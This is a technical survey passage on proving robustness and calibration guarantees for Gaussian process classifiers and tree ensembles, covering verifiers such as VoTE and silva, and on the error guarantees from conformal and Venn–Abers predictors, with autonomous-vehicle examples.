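The first bound, $\Phi(1/\sqrt{1+8})$, is too low because it combines the mean at $x=0$ with the variance at $x=1$, and no single input has both. Splitting the region at 0.5 rules out this combination and raises the bound for the whole region to 0.673, the smaller of the bounds for the two halves.

If a missed obstacle is twice as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle may go only when the probability of a clear road is above two thirds. The bound of 0.631 was too low to prove that it is, but one split raises the bound to 0.673, which is enough. The probability at the midpoint $x=0.25$ is 0.807, so the minimum lies between 0.673 and 0.807. To narrow this gap, the verifier next splits the part with the lowest bound.

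### Why the search can stop at any time, and what it costs

This method is called branch and bound. At every stage, the remaining boxes include every place where the minimum could be, and each box has a proved lower bound. The smallest of these bounds is at most the true minimum, and every probability the verifier has actually computed is at least the true minimum. The user can therefore stop the search at any point and still have a valid interval for the minimum, though it may be wide.

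Blaas and colleagues also proved that the search ends for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero. Dividing the sigmoid's range into $2/\varepsilon$ equal steps keeps the error due to the latent intervals below $\varepsilon/2$. As the boxes shrink, the bounds on the mean and variance converge to the true values, so boxes below a certain size also keep the remaining error below $\varepsilon/2$. A finite number of such boxes covers the region.

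Halving the range of each of ten features creates 1,024 boxes, and halving the range of each of the 196 pixels in a small image creates about $10^{59}$. The search often discards most boxes early, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of features that vary. With more than two classes, it also grows exponentially with the number of classes, because the verifier has to divide a latent space with one dimension per class. The time for each box depends on the number of training examples, and for the upper bound on the variance it can grow with the cube of that number. Sparse approximations reduce this time because the calculation uses only the retained points.

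These theorems assume exact arithmetic, so, as with support vector machines, a proof about the deployed program also has to allow for rounding.

### Results on synthetic data, spam and digits

Blaas and colleagues used 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples from each of three data sets. The first contained synthetic points with two features. The second, SPAM, contained emails represented by 11 features, such as the frequency of the word "free". The third contained images of handwritten 3s and 8s, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels.

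For the digits, only a few selected pixels could vary, usually up to ten. A proof for ten pixels holds only if the other 186 stay fixed, so it might cover a small mark on the image but not a change in lighting. SAVer let all 784 pixels of a larger image vary, though only slightly.

The running times, measured on a laptop and averaged over 50 digits, depended heavily on the size of the region. When each selected pixel could change by 0.25 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, the time rose from under 5 seconds for a few pixels to almost 250 seconds for more than seven. When each could change by only 0.125, ten pixels took a few seconds. These times are for a tolerance of 0.025. With five pixels, the average was still under 2 seconds at a tighter tolerance of 0.01.

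Testing by attack can miss inputs that change the predicted class. For selected synthetic points and digits, the verifier found such inputs in the region, while an attack that follows the slope of the model's output found none. Near one synthetic point, the slope led away from the decision boundary, so the attack failed however large the region was.

The researchers then measured robustness around 50 test inputs from each data set by the width $\pi_{\max}-\pi_{\min}$, where a smaller width means a more robust model. Models trained with expectation propagation were more robust than those trained with Laplace's method, and were also closer to the posterior that a Markov chain sampler produced.

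| Data set | Distance from the sampler, Laplace | Distance from the sampler, expectation propagation | Robustness with expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.04 | 0.14 | about 5 times greater |
| SPAM | 0.35 | 0.32 | slightly greater |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 | about 5 times greater |

Blaas and colleagues conclude that a more accurate posterior makes the classifier more robust. Their results on three data sets can show only a correlation, and the shape of the sigmoid may account for part of it. The Laplace approximation's overly cautious probabilities lie closer to one half, where the sigmoid is steep. Raising $m/\sqrt{1+v}$ from 0.5 to 1 increases the probability by 0.15, but raising it from 2.5 to 3 increases the probability by only 0.005. A more confident model can therefore have narrower probability ranges even if its latent values vary just as much. A narrow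 range is also not good in itself, as the program that always outputs "clear road" showed.

### The probability that a plausible function changes

The minimum $\pi_{\min}$ applies to each input separately. In *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) studied the probability that something goes wrong anywhere in a region. They illustrate the difference with ten independent inputs, each safe with probability 0.85. The probability that all ten are safe is $0.85^{10}$, or about 0.20. A Gaussian process's values at neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, so the difference is usually smaller in a small region, but it doesn't disappear.

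Here the random quantity is the function itself, drawn from the posterior. The theorem limits the probability that its value drops by more than $\delta$ between a test input $x^*$ and some other input in the region:

$$P\bigl(\exists\,x\in T:\ f(x^*)-f(x)>\delta\bigr)\;\le\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\eta^2}{2\xi}\right)$$

The quantity $\eta$ is $\delta$ minus the largest drop in the mean and minus an allowance for how much the function can fluctuate within the region. The bound applies only if $\eta$ is positive. The quantity $\xi$ is the largest variance of the difference between the two function values. For example, if $\delta$ is 2 and the two deductions are 0.5 each, then $\eta$ is 1. The probability of a drop larger than $\delta$ is then at most 0.7% if $\xi=0.1$ and at most 37% if $\xi=0.5$.

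The kernel must be smooth enough that the typical difference between two function values is at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. Gaussian kernels meet this condition. The bound suits a system in which one unknown function determines many outcomes, such as a controller that relies on a learned model throughout a manoeuvre. An engineer could include the chance of a large deviation anywhere in the operating region in a risk budget. But Blaas and colleagues point out that the bound doesn't apply to classification, because a classifier's output is not normally distributed.

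### A bound for the whole input space

The guarantees described so far apply to a chosen region, usually around a known input. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound that holds for every possible starting input. The bound gives a minimum number of features that an attacker must change to turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one. Each changed feature may take any value in its allowed range. This fits an attacker who puts stickers on a road sign, but not fog, which changes every pixel a little.

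For one feature at a time, the method cuts the input space into slices. For each slice and each training example, it calculates the most that the example's kernel term could add to the latent mean as the feature changes. Combining these amounts along every possible path through the slices gives an upper limit on the feature's effect. If the $n$ largest limits add up to less than the distance between a confident "no" and a confident "yes", the attacker has to change more than $n$ features.

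In a small example with three features, the two confidence thresholds were 3.97 apart on the latent scale. Changing any two features could shift the latent mean by at most 3.94, so an attacker would have to change all three. The largest shift in a million trials was 3.49. For a classifier that separated images of 0 and 1, the method proved that an attacker had to change at least three pixels. An attack that changed five succeeded, so the minimum is three, four or five. On a spam data set, the method could not rule out a successful attack that changed only one feature.

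The result depends heavily on what counts as confident. Smith and colleagues set the thresholds at the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training examples' latent values. In the three-feature example, these correspond to probabilities of about 0.12 and 0.87, if we ignore the latent variance. In another example, the thresholds were only 0.321 apart. If they lay symmetrically around zero, "confident" meant probabilities of 0.46 and 0.54. An engineer should take the thresholds from the system's decision rule, which the method allows. The guarantee also does not cover inputs that start between the thresholds, and a smaller change may push these to the wrong side.

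This bound is deterministic, assumes a Gaussian kernel and uses only the latent mean. It becomes looser as the number of training examples grows, so the researchers compressed the training data into a few representative points. On one set of digits, two points gave a guarantee of three pixels with 78% accuracy, while five gave more than 90% accuracy but a guarantee of only two pixels. Patanè and colleagues found that the number of representative points had little effect on their much tighter probability ranges. The two studies measure different properties, but the comparison suggests that the smaller guarantee is partly due to the looseness of the bound.

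### A bound from two training examples

Maeshima and Otsuka (2024), in *Robustness Bounds on the Successful Adversarial Examples*, derived a bound that takes very little computation. It requires only a training example, the nearest training example with the other label, and the kernel values between these two and the altered input. The bound applies to any kernel for which $k(x,x)$ is the same at every input.

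Their classifier treats the labels +1 and −1 as numerical measurements, draws a random value from the resulting prediction, and reports its sign. The bound limits the probability that this draw has the wrong sign. It assumes that the other training examples change the predicted mean by at most $\epsilon$ and that the mean still has the right sign at the altered input. For a classifier that reports the sign of the mean, the second assumption already implies that the attack fails.

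In their test on photographs, Maeshima and Otsuka moved each image a distance of 10 towards the nearest image of the other class, which was about 90 away on average. At that average distance, their formula gives bounds between 0.33 and 0.50 for the six kernel settings they tried. The weakest bound is no better than a coin toss, because the kernel is so narrow that the training data don't influence the prediction for the altered image. They also report that the bound sometimes failed when they set $\epsilon$ to zero.

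Turning the formula into a proof would require establishing a valid $\epsilon$ for all the altered inputs, which is itself a verification problem. An engineer could still use the formula to screen the training data, since it identifies pairs of similar examples with different labels and is quick to recalculate when examples are removed.

### What the proofs take for granted

All four methods start from a fitted model and do not check whether its kernel suits the data. In the earlier one-label example, a length scale that was too long raised the probability from 0.50 to 0.70 at a distance of 3. A verifier would correctly prove that the probability stays at or above 0.70 everywhere within that distance. A vehicle that proceeds only when the probability is at least two thirds would therefore drive on throughout the region.

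The same applies to the approximation of the posterior. Blaas and colleagues used Laplace's method when they searched for inputs that change the class, so their results hold exactly for the approximate model, whose probabilities tend to be underconfident.

Even if the kernel is wrong, the probability ranges of Blaas and colleagues and the feature counts of Smith and colleagues still correctly describe the program's output. The other two bounds are probabilities under the model, so a limit of 0.7% may not hold in practice if the kernel is wrong.

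Choosing the kernel to improve the guarantee can make this worse. When Smith and colleagues raised the length scale from about 2 to 10 in a test on full-size images of 0 and 1, the guarantee increased from 15 pixels to 76, and accuracy also rose. A longer length scale makes the model harder to attack, but it also makes the model confident farther from its training data. Test accuracy wouldn't reveal this unless the test set included inputs that far away.

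## How do tree ensembles express confidence, and what can be proved about them?

A tree ensemble divides the input space into boxes and gives every input in a box the same probability. This makes exact verification possible if there are few enough boxes to check. It also means the probability stops changing once an input lies beyond the last split.

### From leaves to a probability

A decision tree sends an input through a series of comparisons to an end point called a leaf. In a random forest, each leaf stores how often each class occurred among the training examples that reached it. If three of four patients in a leaf had sepsis, the tree outputs 0.75. The forest's probability is the average over its $B$ trees, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, define it:

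$$p(x)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}t_b(x)$$

Some forests count votes instead of averaging leaf frequencies, with each tree voting for the most common class in its leaf. The two rules can predict different classes. If the frequencies of sepsis in three trees' leaves are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, two trees vote for sepsis, but the average is only 0.43. The rules agree when every leaf contains a single class.

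In boosted trees, a leaf can hold any real number, and a sigmoid turns the sum into a probability:

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-\sum_b t_b(x)\bigr)}$$

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) gives an example in which three trees judge a loan application. The trees output 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72, which sum to 2.27 and give a probability of 0.91.

### How the probabilities go wrong

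Averaging pulls a forest's probabilities away from 0 and 1. Suppose the true probability of an obstacle is 0. No tree can output less than 0, so the average is 0 only if every tree outputs 0. Since the trees train on different random samples, a few will probably put the input in a leaf that contains some obstacles. If 90 trees output 0 and 10 output 0.3, the forest's probability is 0.03. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana gave this explanation in their 2005 comparison of classifiers.

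Adding trees doesn't remove the distortion, because the average approaches the mean of all the trees the training procedure could produce. A vehicle that counts a miss as 100 times as bad as a needless stop may go only when the probability is below about 0.01, so an estimate of 0.03 would make it stop on an empty road. A calibration curve can correct the distortion on average, and the developers of the sepsis test fitted one for their forest.

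Boosting can err in the opposite direction. Suppose a leaf contains only positive examples, all with a current probability of $p$. A standard boosting step then adds $\eta/p$ to their sums, where $\eta$ is a small constant called the learning rate. With $\eta=0.1$, each such tree adds at least 0.1, so 100 of them can move a probability from 0.5 to above 0.9999 without any new data. Engineers limit this growth by penalising large leaf values or by stopping early.

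Both kinds of ensemble give constant outputs beyond their outermost splits. If no tree compares body temperature with anything above 39.5 °C, a reading of 40 °C and a faulty reading of 400 °C get the same probability when the other inputs are the same. That probability depends on the outermost leaves and might be 0.5 or 0.99, whereas the probability from a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel returns to one half far from the training data.

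### Splitting doubt by disagreement

A forest contains many separate estimates, so we can measure how much they disagree. The usual measure starts from entropy, which expresses the doubt in a probability in bits:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 at $p=0.5$ and 0 at $p=0$ or $p=1$. The entropy of the forest's average probability is at least as large as the average entropy of its trees. The difference between them is the disagreement:

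$$D=H\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_b p_b\right)-\frac{1}{B}\sum_b H(p_b)$$

Researchers commonly interpret the trees' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and $D$ as epistemic uncertainty. Four forests with the same average probability show how this works:

| Outputs of the individual trees | Forest's probability | Trees' average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
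| Half 0, half 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Half one third, half two thirds | 0.5 | 0.92 bits | 0.08 bits |

If every tree outputs 0.5, the outputs all indicate that the classes overlap, and more data would probably not help. If half output 0 and half output 1, each tree predicts one class with full confidence, but which class it predicts depends on the random sample used to train it.

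Shaker and Hüllermeier applied this split to random forests in 2020. When the forest abstained on its most uncertain inputs, accuracy on the rest tended to rise. This shows that the measures can rank inputs usefully, but not that they separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because an input can be difficult for either reason.

Boosted trees need a different approach because each tree corrects the sum of the earlier ones and isn't an estimate on its own. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2021) therefore compared several complete boosted models. Disagreement among these models helped detect anomalous inputs but did little to improve the estimate of total uncertainty.

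Wimmer and colleagues argued in 2023 that these entropy measures can be incoherent. The third row of the table shows one of the problems. Tree predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1 seem to indicate complete ignorance, but their disagreement is only 0.28 bits, far below the maximum.

How the trees are grown matters even more. Many forests grow each tree until every leaf contains one class, so each tree outputs 0 or 1. The trees' average entropy is then zero everywhere, and the measure counts all uncertainty as epistemic, even where the classes overlap and more data would not separate them. A common remedy adds one imaginary example of each class to every leaf, so that a leaf with a single positive example outputs two thirds instead of 1. If all the leaves held single examples, this would move a forest from the second row of the table to the fourth and cut the disagreement from 1 bit to 0.08,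 without changing the training data or the splits.

Disagreement among the trees also fails to identify inputs far from the training data, because it is constant beyond the outermost splits. If the outermost leaves all predict the same class, disagreement there is zero, however far away the input is.

### Proof by checking boxes

Consider a forest of two trees that estimates the probability that a road is clear. Each tree makes one comparison. The first uses the strength of a radar echo, $r$, and outputs 0.9 if $r\le 4$ and 0.3 otherwise. The second uses a camera measurement, $c$, and outputs 0.8 if $c\le 6$ and 0.4 otherwise. Together they make four boxes:

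| Radar echo | Camera measurement | Probability that the road is clear |
|---|---|---|
| at most 4 | at most 6 | 0.85 |
| at most 4 | above 6 | 0.65 |
| above 4 | at most 6 | 0.55 |
| above 4 | above 6 | 0.35 |

If each measurement can change by up to 1.5 from the input $r=2$, $c=5$, the radar echo stays below 4 but the camera measurement can cross 6, so the region of possible inputs touches the first two boxes. Both boxes have probabilities above one half, which proves that the class stays the same. The check also gives the exact range of the probability, 0.65 to 0.85. If the vehicle may go only when the probability is above 0.75, any input in the region with $c$ above 6 is a counterexample.

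Verifying the tree ensembles required no approximation, whereas verifiers for nonlinear support vector machines and Gaussian processes had to bound curved functions. Zhao and colleagues formally prove the facts this method relies on: the boxes cover the whole input space, they do not overlap, and each has one class and one confidence.

The difficulty is the number of boxes. A forest of 25 trees with 8 leaves each has $8^{25}$, or about $4\times10^{22}$, combinations of leaves. Usually, no input can reach most of them. In an example from Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, one tree tests whether $x\le 0$ and another whether $x\le 5$. No input can be both at most 0 and above 5, so only three of the four combinations are possible.

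The number of features determines how much this helps. If the 175 splits in the 25 trees are divided evenly among six features, about 29 each, the thresholds cut each feature's range into about 30 intervals, so the space has at most about 750 million boxes. If every split tests a different pixel of an image, every combination is possible and all $4\times10^{22}$ boxes exist.

### VoTE and the collision detector

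Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles) to list the possible boxes. It starts with the region to be checked, splits it by the leaves of the first tree, splits each piece by those of the second, and so on, discarding empty pieces as soon as they appear. It also uses the same 32-bit arithmetic, in the same order, as the libraries that trained the models, which avoids the rounding mismatches that can undermine proofs about other classifiers.

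VoTE also has a much faster method that adds up the smallest leaf value of every tree to get a lower bound on the output, and the largest to get an upper bound. The bounds are valid if the last step of the calculation preserves order, as division by the number of trees does. The 2019 paper wrongly claims the same for softmax, which turns one sum per class into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose the sum for class 1 is always 0 and the sum for class 2 lies between 0 and 2. The method gives class 1 a lower bound of 0.5, but its probability falls to 0.12 when the sum for class 2 is 2. The correct lower bound combines the lowest sum for class 1 with the highest sum for class 2. The error doesn't affect random forests or two-class models with a sigmoid.

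In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani combined the fast and the exact methods. VoTE first bounds the output over the whole region and splits the region only if the bounds don't settle the question. In the two-tree example, suppose we ask whether the road is classed as clear everywhere. The initial bounds are 0.35 and 0.85, so VoTE splits on the first tree. Where $r\le 4$, the new bounds are 0.65 and 0.85, so that half needs no further work. Where $r>4$, they are 0.35 and 0.55, so VoTE splits again and finds the box where the output is 0.35. The method is complete because in the worst case it splits on every tree, which gives an exact answer.

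VoTE was tested on a detector that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. A simulator supplied 30,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples with six features, such as the vehicles' distance and rotation speeds. Each feature could change by up to 0.05, on a scale where most features run from 0 to 1. "Robust" in the table means that VoTE proved the classifier correct for every such change to a test example. All the ensembles in the table have 25 trees.

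| Ensemble | Maximum depth | Accuracy | Robust | Time with refinement | Time without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 5 | 85.7% | 65.5% | 1 s | 4 s |
| Random forest | 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 1 s | 285 s |
| Random forest | 15 | 92.9% | 35.1% | 2 s | 1,637 s |
| Boosted trees | 5 | 93.8% | 40.4% | 1 s | 3 s |
| Boosted trees | 10 | 95.6% | 34.0% | 1 s | 64 s |
| Boosted trees | 15 | 96.0% | 34.0% | 5 s | 576 s |

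The more accurate models were generally less robust. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani suspect that overfitting is the cause. In their 2019 paper, they added 25 noisy copies of every training example, which raised robustness by up to 10.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The resulting trees were also harder to verify. For the largest forest, verification time without refinement rose from 42 minutes to almost 15 hours.

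Some of the failures may not be errors. If a small change in distance turns a near miss into a collision, the classifier should change its prediction. The definition assumes that the true class is the same everywhere in the region, which isn't always the case for collisions.

### Fragile forests and robust boosted trees

Images are much harder for VoTE. On handwritten digits, where every pixel could change by one brightness step out of 255, VoTE took about two hours to check a forest of 50 trees with a maximum depth of 10. The forest was 94.7% accurate but robust on only 31.4% of the test images. VoTE did not finish checking the forest of 75 trees.

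By contrast, SAVer proved most support vector machine predictions on its sample of digits robust to changes eight times as large. VoTE is complete, so a loose verifier can't explain the forest's poor result. A plausible cause is that most background pixels are exactly 0, so trees often split just above 0, and a single brightness step crosses many thresholds.

Two studies of boosted trees reached very different results. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found that 50 boosted trees of depth 10 were robust on 16.0% of the images. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, trained an ensemble of the same size with almost the same accuracy and found it robust on 94.0%. The results may differ because Ranzato and Zanella used the training library's default learning rate, whereas Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani had raised it to 0.5 in their earlier paper.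 Neither figure therefore holds for boosted trees in general.

Ranzato and Zanella's verifier, silva, applies the same abstract interpretation they used for support vector machines. The method is complete for trees because a comparison such as $x\le 4$ cuts a box exactly into two boxes. When a proof fails, silva returns a set of counterexamples. For one image of a 7, it found a change of at most one brightness step per pixel that left a 100-tree forest tied between 2 and 7.

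Another test applied silva to classifiers for measurements of electric motor currents, which have 48 features. A forest of 35 trees was 99.7% accurate, but only 26.2% of its predictions were stable when each feature could change by 1% of its range.

As with support vector machines, instability can be a sign of error. One forest of 50 trees trained to classify digits misclassified about 3.5% of the images, and nearly all of these predictions were unstable. If the system abstained on every unstable prediction, it would be wrong on about 0.2% of the remaining images. But it would abstain on more than half of all images, most of which it had classified correctly.

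### Do the verifiers agree?

In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) ran VoTE and silva on identical models with the same time limit, and VoTE was usually somewhat faster. On the slowest model, VoTE needed 68 megabytes of memory, compared with about 51,000 for silva. Ranzato and Zanella reported that silva was faster, but they compared the tools on separately trained models.

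Whenever the two tools solved the same number of images, they found the same number to be robust. This is the more useful result for safety. Two independently written programs are unlikely to share a bug, so their agreement is evidence that their verdicts are right.

The same paper tested other properties on a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. The original system used 45 neural networks to choose between "clear of conflict" and four turning commands. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani replaced every training example that broke one of ten requirements, then trained boosted trees to imitate the networks. One requirement limits which commands are allowed when the aircraft are far apart vertically.

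The trees were more than 95% accurate, but four of the ten requirements failed for at least one model. The training data contained no violations, yet violations still occurred between the examples. Most checks took about a second per model, although one took over ten minutes. The paper describes the ten requirements as sanity checks that do not make a complete safety argument.

### Integer programming, graphs and Veritas

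VoTE and silva check a region that the user has chosen, whereas Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph showed in 2016 how to find the smallest change to an input that alters its class. They gave every comparison and every leaf a 0-or-1 variable. Constraints ensure that exactly one leaf is selected in each tree and that the comparisons are consistent, so that $x\le 4$ implies $x\le 6$. An integer-programming solver then minimises the distance from the original input while requiring a different class. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) credits them with the first use of this technique on tree ensembles.

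In 2019, Chen and colleagues turned the problem into a graph search. Each leaf is a point, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, all of them share at least one input, so a possible combination is a set of leaves, one from each tree, that are all joined to one another. The lowest output is the smallest total leaf value of any such set.

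To save time, the method divides the trees into small groups, finds the worst combination in each group and adds the results. The sum is a sound bound but may be too pessimistic, because the worst boxes of two groups need not overlap. Merging groups tightens the bound but takes longer.

Devos, Meert and Davis introduced Veritas in their 2021 paper, *Versatile verification of tree ensembles*. They argued that most existing tools solve only one type of problem and require exact solutions, which are not always feasible. Veritas searches for an ensemble's highest or lowest output under conditions the user sets. It explores the most promising combinations of leaves first and keeps upper and lower bounds on the answer, so the user can stop at any time. As with Platt scaling, bounds on the sum of a two-class boosted model also bound its predicted probability.

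### Why the problem is hard, and trees that avoid it

Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a small change can alter an ensemble's class is NP-complete. Running the classifier is a quick way to check a proposed counterexample, but every known algorithm for finding one or ruling it out can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble. Faster tools make many practical cases easy but can't eliminate the hard ones. In the motor-current test, silva solved over 99% of inputs in under 30 seconds but took almost 23 minutes on one.

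How hard a tree ensemble is to verify depends on which input changes are allowed. If each tree makes only one comparison and every feature has its own limit, a verifier can find the worst value of each feature separately. If the limit is on the total change instead, the attacker has to choose which features to change. This problem is NP-hard, as is the similar problem of packing a bag with the most valuable items under a weight limit.

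Calzavara and colleagues proposed training ensembles that avoid the cases that are hard to verify. The method fixes the largest change per feature, $\delta$, before training and keeps thresholds for the same feature in different trees more than $2\delta$ apart. A change of at most $\delta$ can then move a feature across thresholds in at most one tree.

Suppose $x=5$ may change by up to 1, and two trees have thresholds at 4.5 and 5.5. The worst leaf of one tree might require $x\le 4.5$ and the worst leaf of the other $x>5.5$. No input can reach both leaves, so the sum of their values may not be the true worst case. If the thresholds are instead at 5.5 and 8, only the first tree can change its answer, so the sum of the worst leaves is exact and verification takes one pass through the trees.

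The method first covered forests that count votes, and *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extended it to boosted trees. For boosted trees, the check is fast when the change in each feature is limited separately, but it remains NP-hard for most limits on the total change. The restriction on thresholds can reduce accuracy, and a later proof for a larger $\delta$ may require retraining.

### Rotated and rescaled images

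Changing every pixel by the same small amount is a poor model of what a camera sees on the road. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*, combined changes in lighting with rotation or scaling. For rotation, they rotated each digit to 1,001 angles from 0° to 10° and recorded each pixel's smallest and largest values. They then extended each range down by two brightness steps and up by three, and passed the resulting box to VoTE.

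The models failed badly, even though half of their training images were randomly rotated or rescaled copies. These are the results for the largest ensembles, with 20 trees each:

| Test | Ensemble | Accuracy | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, rotation and lighting | Random forest | 83.20% | 1.37% |
| Digits, rotation and lighting | Boosted trees | 91.61% | 20.21% |
| Letters, 10% scaling and lighting | Random forest | 54.41% | 3.51% |
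| Letters, 10% scaling and lighting | Boosted trees | 71.56% | 0.10% |

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that tree ensembles perform very poorly under such changes, but the test is stricter because it also includes smudged images that no rotation would produce. The pixels of a real digit change together when it rotates, while the box lets each pixel take any value in its range independently. A counterexample may therefore be one of the smudged images. Running the classifier on the rotated digits would show how often it fails in practice.

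A successful proof also has a gap, because the method computes its ranges at separate angles and does not bound the pixel values between them. The angles are only 0.01° apart and the lighting margin probably covers the difference, but a safety argument would need to show that it does.

### Verifiers that take confidence into account

Recent verifiers go beyond checking individual inputs. Zhao and colleagues ask how much of the input space is robust. No useful classifier is robust everywhere, because some nearly identical inputs always fall on opposite sides of its decision boundary. They therefore count only inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold $\kappa$. With $\kappa=0.9$, a violation is an input that the model classifies with more than 90% confidence but assigns to another class after a small permitted change.

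Their tool, BoxQTE, searches for pairs of boxes that contain such violations. Like Veritas, it keeps lower and upper bounds, here on the share of confident inputs that are robust. This share is measured over the input space. Real patients or road scenes occupy a tiny part of that space, so a model that is robust on 99% of it could still fail on most real inputs.

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) presents XCount, a tool that counts the regions in which changing only certain features can move the output by more than a chosen gap. In the two-tree example, the camera measurement can change the probability by 0.20 and the radar echo by 0.30. With a gap of 0.25, XCount finds no such regions for the camera and four for the radar.

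Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems with 10 to 100 trees, and it was about ten times as fast as the alternatives. The count is approximate, and its error stays within a stated bound with a stated probability. The count is useful for comparing two models, but it doesn't prove that any particular input is safe, and it gives a tiny region the same weight as a huge one.

In an older paper, *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani bound confidence in the simplest way, by letting the user state a lower and an upper limit for each class's output. They tested only that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which is true of any correctly computed average of frequencies. Tighter limits would be more informative, and they can apply to inputs arbitrarily far from the training data because the tool accepts features with infinite ranges.

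Suppose the radar in the two-tree example normally reports values from 0 to 10, and the vehicle may go only if the probability of a clear road is above 0.75. For every echo above 10, the probability is 0.55 or 0.35, so the vehicle stops. But if the radar breaks and reports −999, that reading falls in the box with $r\le 4$. If the camera measurement is at most 6, the probability is then 0.85, and the vehicle drives on. A verifier would find this fault by checking a single box.

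## What error rates can held-out data guarantee?

Held-out data can guarantee an average error rate for new cases from the same source. This guarantee does not depend on how the classifier works internally, so it applies equally to a support vector machine, a forest or a neural network.

### Split conformal prediction

A conformal predictor outputs a set of classes instead of a single class. In split conformal prediction, the simplest version, an engineer chooses a score that is high when a class fits an input badly, such as 1 minus the classifier's probability for that class. The program then computes this score for the true class of each of $n$ held-out examples.

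It then sorts the scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as the cut, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

With 19 scores and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the cut is the 18th smallest score. For a new input, the program outputs every class whose score is no higher than the cut. If the cut is 0.85, these are the classes with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.70 for "car", 0.20 for "bicycle" and 0.10 for "pedestrian" gets the set {car, bicycle}.

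The guarantee assumes that the 19 held-out cases and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of the 20 cases are equally likely. Leaving ties aside, the score of the new input's true class is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among the 20 scores. It is at or below the cut exactly when its rank is 18 or lower, so the set contains the true class with probability 18/20, or 90%. This holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier produces larger sets.

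The same argument shows how low an error rate the data can guarantee. With 19 scores, setting the cut at the largest score guarantees an error rate of at most 1/20. To guarantee a lower rate, the program has to output every class for every input. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million without doing this takes at least 999,999 scores.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the rate from a single small set may be well below it. With 19 independent examples, the resulting system has about an 8% chance of including the true class less than 80% of the time. With 999 examples, the long-run rate will usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

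### Why the guarantee is only an average

Suppose that a vehicle takes 90% of its images in daytime and 10% at night. If the prediction sets contain the true class for 98% of the daytime images but only 18% of the night images, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 90%. A 90% guarantee therefore holds even though the sets miss the true class for 82% of the night images.

A separate cutoff for each group solves this if the engineer knows the groups in advance and has enough examples of each. The groups can also be the true classes. A cutoff computed only from held-out pedestrians limits how often the prediction set omits "pedestrian" when the object is one, which is more useful for a vehicle than limiting the overall error rate. But no list of groups can cover every kind of case.

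The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the inputs on which the system acts. Suppose there are two classes, "road clear" and "obstacle", and the vehicle acts when the prediction set contains only one of them. If half of all inputs get a set with both, those sets are never wrong, so all the errors fall on the other half. An overall error rate of 10% means that 20% of the single-class sets are wrong.

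### Venn–Abers predictors

Someone who needs a probability rather than a set can use a Venn–Abers predictor, which outputs two probabilities for each input. In *Venn-Abers Predictors*, Vovk and Petej (2012) built it on isotonic regression, the step-function method described earlier as an alternative to Platt scaling.

In the earlier example with six held-out examples, isotonic regression gave the highest scores a probability of 1 based on only two positives. For a new input with a higher score than all six, the Venn–Abers method adds the input to the data and runs the regression twice, first with the label 0 and then with the label 1. The first run pools the new input with the two positives and gives it a probability of 2/3 (about 0.67), and the second gives it a probability of 1. The method outputs both probabilities. With 100 positives at the top instead of two, they would be 0.99 and 1.

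The original method also retrains the classifier with each of the two labels. The version in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) keeps a trained classifier fixed and repeats only the regression, which takes much less computation.

Vovk and Petej proved that, of the two probabilities, the one computed with the true label is perfectly calibrated if the data are independent and come from the same distribution. Isotonic regression sorts the examples into blocks and gives each block the share of positives in it. When the new input is included with its true label, it is equally likely to be any member of its block, so its chance of being positive equals that share. Nobody knows in advance which of the two probabilities is the calibrated one, but if they are close together, using either makes little difference.

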